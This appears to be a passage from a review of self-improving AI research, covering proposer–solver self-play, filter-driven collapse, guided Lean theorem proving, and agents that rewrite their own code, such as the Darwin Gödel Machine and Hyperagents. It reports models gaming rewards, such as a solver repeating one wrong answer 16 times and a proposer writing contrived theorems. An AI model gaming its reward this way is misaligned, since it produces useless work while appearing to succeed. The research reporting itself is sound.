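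Training raised a coding model's average score on human-written tests of coding and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4. The model had 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It had not practised on any human-written problems, yet it beat the best earlier model in the comparison by 1.8 points. Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On puzzles like those in training, the smallest model seemed to level off at around 200 training steps, while the larger two kept improving. All three had the same reward, judge and task language, so the smallest model's size probably caused its early plateau.

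Zhao and colleagues also tried training a different 7-billion-parameter model only as a solver, with no reward for writing good puzzles. The average score was 45.4, compared with 46.8 when both roles were trained. Hiding earlier puzzles from the proposer had a larger effect, lowering the average to 43.8. In this test, remembering past tasks mattered more than rewarding the model for inventing good ones. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) ran a similar system on optimisation problems for 15 rounds and found that training the proposer and reusing stored tasks both contributed.

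### Why the puzzles dry up

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes two systems that soon followed. In R-Zero, a challenger learns to pose problems at the edge of a solver's ability. Agent0 extends this method to tasks that require tools. The survey's main conclusion about such systems is that they easily become unstable.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that the filter on new puzzles matters more than the reward. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write programs and predict their output. With a filter like the one in Absolute Zero, the model's accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, whichever reward they used. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1%.

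The collapse had two causes, both faults in how answers were judged. In some runs, the solver earned more when its 16 answers to a puzzle agreed, so it could get the full reward by giving the same wrong answer 16 times. In others, it earned reward only for correct answers, but the store filled up with programs whose output varied from run to run, so the solver had nothing stable to learn. When Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler language where every program has exactly one output, the second kind of collapse disappeared.

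The filtered runs also stalled. In one, the model learned quickly for 160 steps while new puzzles were arriving, made slower progress by practising old ones until about step 440, and then stopped improving. Late in a similar run, fewer than 1% of the proposed puzzles were entering the store. When Pu and colleagues relaxed the filter after step 150 to let in 5% of the faulty programs, accuracy at step 450 was 42%, compared with 67% under the strict filter.

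They trace this ceiling to the proposer's limited capacity to come up with new problems, and suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside. The proposer had stopped finding puzzles of a suitable difficulty. The task language was not the limit, since Python allows endlessly many programs, and the theoretical limits on closed machines could not have mattered after only 440 steps.

### Asking a model what is worth learning

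Choosing tasks by difficulty or learning progress can also produce dull ones. A robot could make progress for years by learning to roll a ball 1 metre, then 1.01 metres, and so on. *OMNI* (2023) addresses this by using a language model to pick out interesting tasks, because the model has learned from human writing what people tend to find worthwhile. Agents trained on tasks chosen with the model's help did better than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model writes the code for new environments and their rewards.

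The judge's standard for what is interesting stays fixed in both. Because that standard comes from human writing, the judge can recognise many kinds of interest that nobody could put into a formula, but it might also reject a task that no person had ever thought worthwhile.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, added a judge of this sort to a system that proves theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The system has 3,323 target theorems, and for each one the solver has not yet proved, a proposer writes an easier, related theorem for practice. When the proposer's reward depended only on how hard the solver found these theorems, the proposer began to write long, contrived ones. Over 80% of their conclusions came to contain alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the targets' conclusions. The solver could prove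 more and more of these practice theorems, but that did not help it prove the targets.

Bailey and colleagues therefore had a copy of the original model act as a guide, which scores each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is the theorem's difficulty score multiplied by the guide's score. After 200 rounds, their 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the targets than a model almost a hundred times its size did in four attempts at each. But the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target by then, so ordinary reinforcement learning, which also allows many attempts, is a fairer comparison. The guided system proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved, though it ran for about twice as long.

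The researchers fitted curves to estimate where each version would level off. The estimates were 67.1% of the targets with the guide and 65.5% without it, a small difference given that they could vary by about 1.1 points depending on which data went into the fit. A system with a frozen proposer did worse than either, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer could write. A system whose proposer had no guide and never saw the targets did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

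A proposer that never learns runs out of useful tasks, and one that learns from a poorly designed reward produces useless ones. The solver can also stall progress. Under one popular training method, its answers became so uniform that it proved each practice theorem either every time or never. The proposer got no reward in either case, so it had nothing to learn from.

The targets, the Lean checker and the guide all stay fixed. Bailey and colleagues expect that the guide would also have to learn for the hardest problems, since what makes a good practice theorem changes as the solver improves. Instead of using a guide's rating, *CompassPlay* (2026) measures how learning from a task would change the solver, and rewards the task if the change is in much the same direction as learning from a set of reference problems would produce. That direction shifts as the solver learns, but in the coding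 experiments the reference problems stay the same.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent can also work on its own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple program that lets a language model read, run and edit code. The agent modifies this program, and the system tests the new version on a benchmark, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would need a proof before each change. If the new version can still edit code, it joins an archive of possible parents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are most likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

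A largely random procedure written by the researchers chooses what to improve. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) describes this procedure on SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks. The system sometimes picks a general fault, such as a tendency to return no answer. Otherwise, at least 42% of the time, it draws one of the tasks that the parent failed. A second language model then reads the record of that failure and proposes an improvement for the agent to carry out.

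After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On the full set of Polyglot exercises, which cover several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model never changed, so these gains came from the program around it. For instance, agents began viewing selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and making several attempts at a task and submitting the best.

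Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran weaker versions of the system. The Polyglot figures below come from a smaller sample of tasks, on which the first agent scored 14%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

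Removing the archive eliminated nearly all the progress, because one bad modification could spoil everything after it. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them. All four versions used the same benchmark, so their different stopping points came from differences in search and memory. Most of these figures may come from single runs, but three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of only 2.3 points.

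The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot rewrite the random selection step in its procedure for improving itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction by letting agents edit the procedure they use to improve themselves. A separate program for improving that procedure would need another program to improve it, and so on without end, so the researchers put everything into one program that can edit itself. They ran it five times for 100 rounds on two kinds of task at once. In one, the agents predicted whether conferences would accept research papers. The median run produced an agent that was right 71% of the time, compared with 63% for a hand-built system.

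The median on this task stayed at zero when the first agent made every modification or when there was no archive. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because the first agent scored zero only by giving its answers in the wrong format. A Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted to the task by hand reached 59%, and the difference from 71% was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that agents can usefully revise how they choose their next improvement, but not that this clearly beats a procedure designed by people. The tests and the language model stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish unbounded improvement.

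Other successors concentrated on choosing better parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the success of an agent's descendants to guide the search. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares that system with a newer one on 60 SWE-bench tasks. Both started at 41 tasks solved (68.3%). The Huxley version reached 44 (73.3%) and the Mendel version reached 47 (78.3%), a difference of three tasks.

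*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Mendel version solved 56 of 60 Polyglot tasks (93.3%). The benchmark will soon cause a plateau, because its score cannot distinguish an agent that solves all 60 tasks from a better one. It is less clear what would stop the original Darwin Gödel Machine from improving. Its runs ended after 80 rounds, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether longer runs would have brought further gains, though they expect the unchanging language model to limit the system.

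### Whether any system revised its objective

POET's formula for scoring walkers, Absolute Zero's reward for correct answers and the Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmark did not change during a run, since each would rank the same records in the same order at the end as at the start. Absolute Zero's proposer is a less clear case because its reward depends on the current solver. Its target moves, as the generator's does in a generative adversarial network, but the rules for rewarding the proposer and solver stay the same.

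Some systems write objectives for other learners. In their second kind of task, the self-editing agents designed reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. In the final test, they had to make its body rise as high as possible. They almost always found rewards that made it jump, whereas the hand-adapted system often only made it stand tall. The agents chose the robot's reward, but that choice was scored by a fixed measurement of the robot's behaviour.

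*Reward Engine* (2026) describes a system that comes closer to revising its own standard. For each task, the system writes criteria and automatic checks, tests them against counterexamples, and freezes them while an agent revises its work. Between rounds, it can rewrite the criteria in response to defects found. The old and new criteria might well rank two pieces of work differently, so the agent's standard can change. But the procedure for writing the criteria stays the same. The paper outlines a further loop that would refine this procedure, but does not evaluate it.

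The criteria are frozen so that a score cannot rise just because they changed. Anyone who wants to show that changing objectives helps faces the same problem and needs a separate, fixed measure. *Reward Engine* uses benchmark scores for this.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a 2026 system cited in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), seems to go further, judging by its subtitle, "Co-evolving agents and their evaluators". If those evaluators determine which agents survive, the agents' objective changes during the run, although a fixed rule might still select the evaluators. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had similarly suggested evolving the tasks along with the agents so that improvement would not depend on a single objective.

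Several of these systems produced new functions under fixed objectives. Walkers jumped over stumps and agents viewed selected lines of a file, which nothing in their systems had done before, and selection favoured both abilities for their effects. The file viewer better illustrates one function supporting another, because later agents could use it when they edited their own code. Programmers have had such tools for decades, and the language model's training text probably included examples of them. The viewer was still new to the system, just as eating citrate was new to the bacteria in those flasks, though not to bacteria in general.

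The benchmark scores are weaker evidence, because a model whose average rises from 40 to 50 may be doing the same things more reliably. Zhao and colleagues noticed that their models often wrote step-by-step plans as comments inside their code. This habit is a better candidate for a new function, though they mention that a much larger model had shown it too. These experiments tracked scores and solved tasks but didn't count new functions as they appeared, so it is hard to tell whether invention slowed when the gains in scores did.
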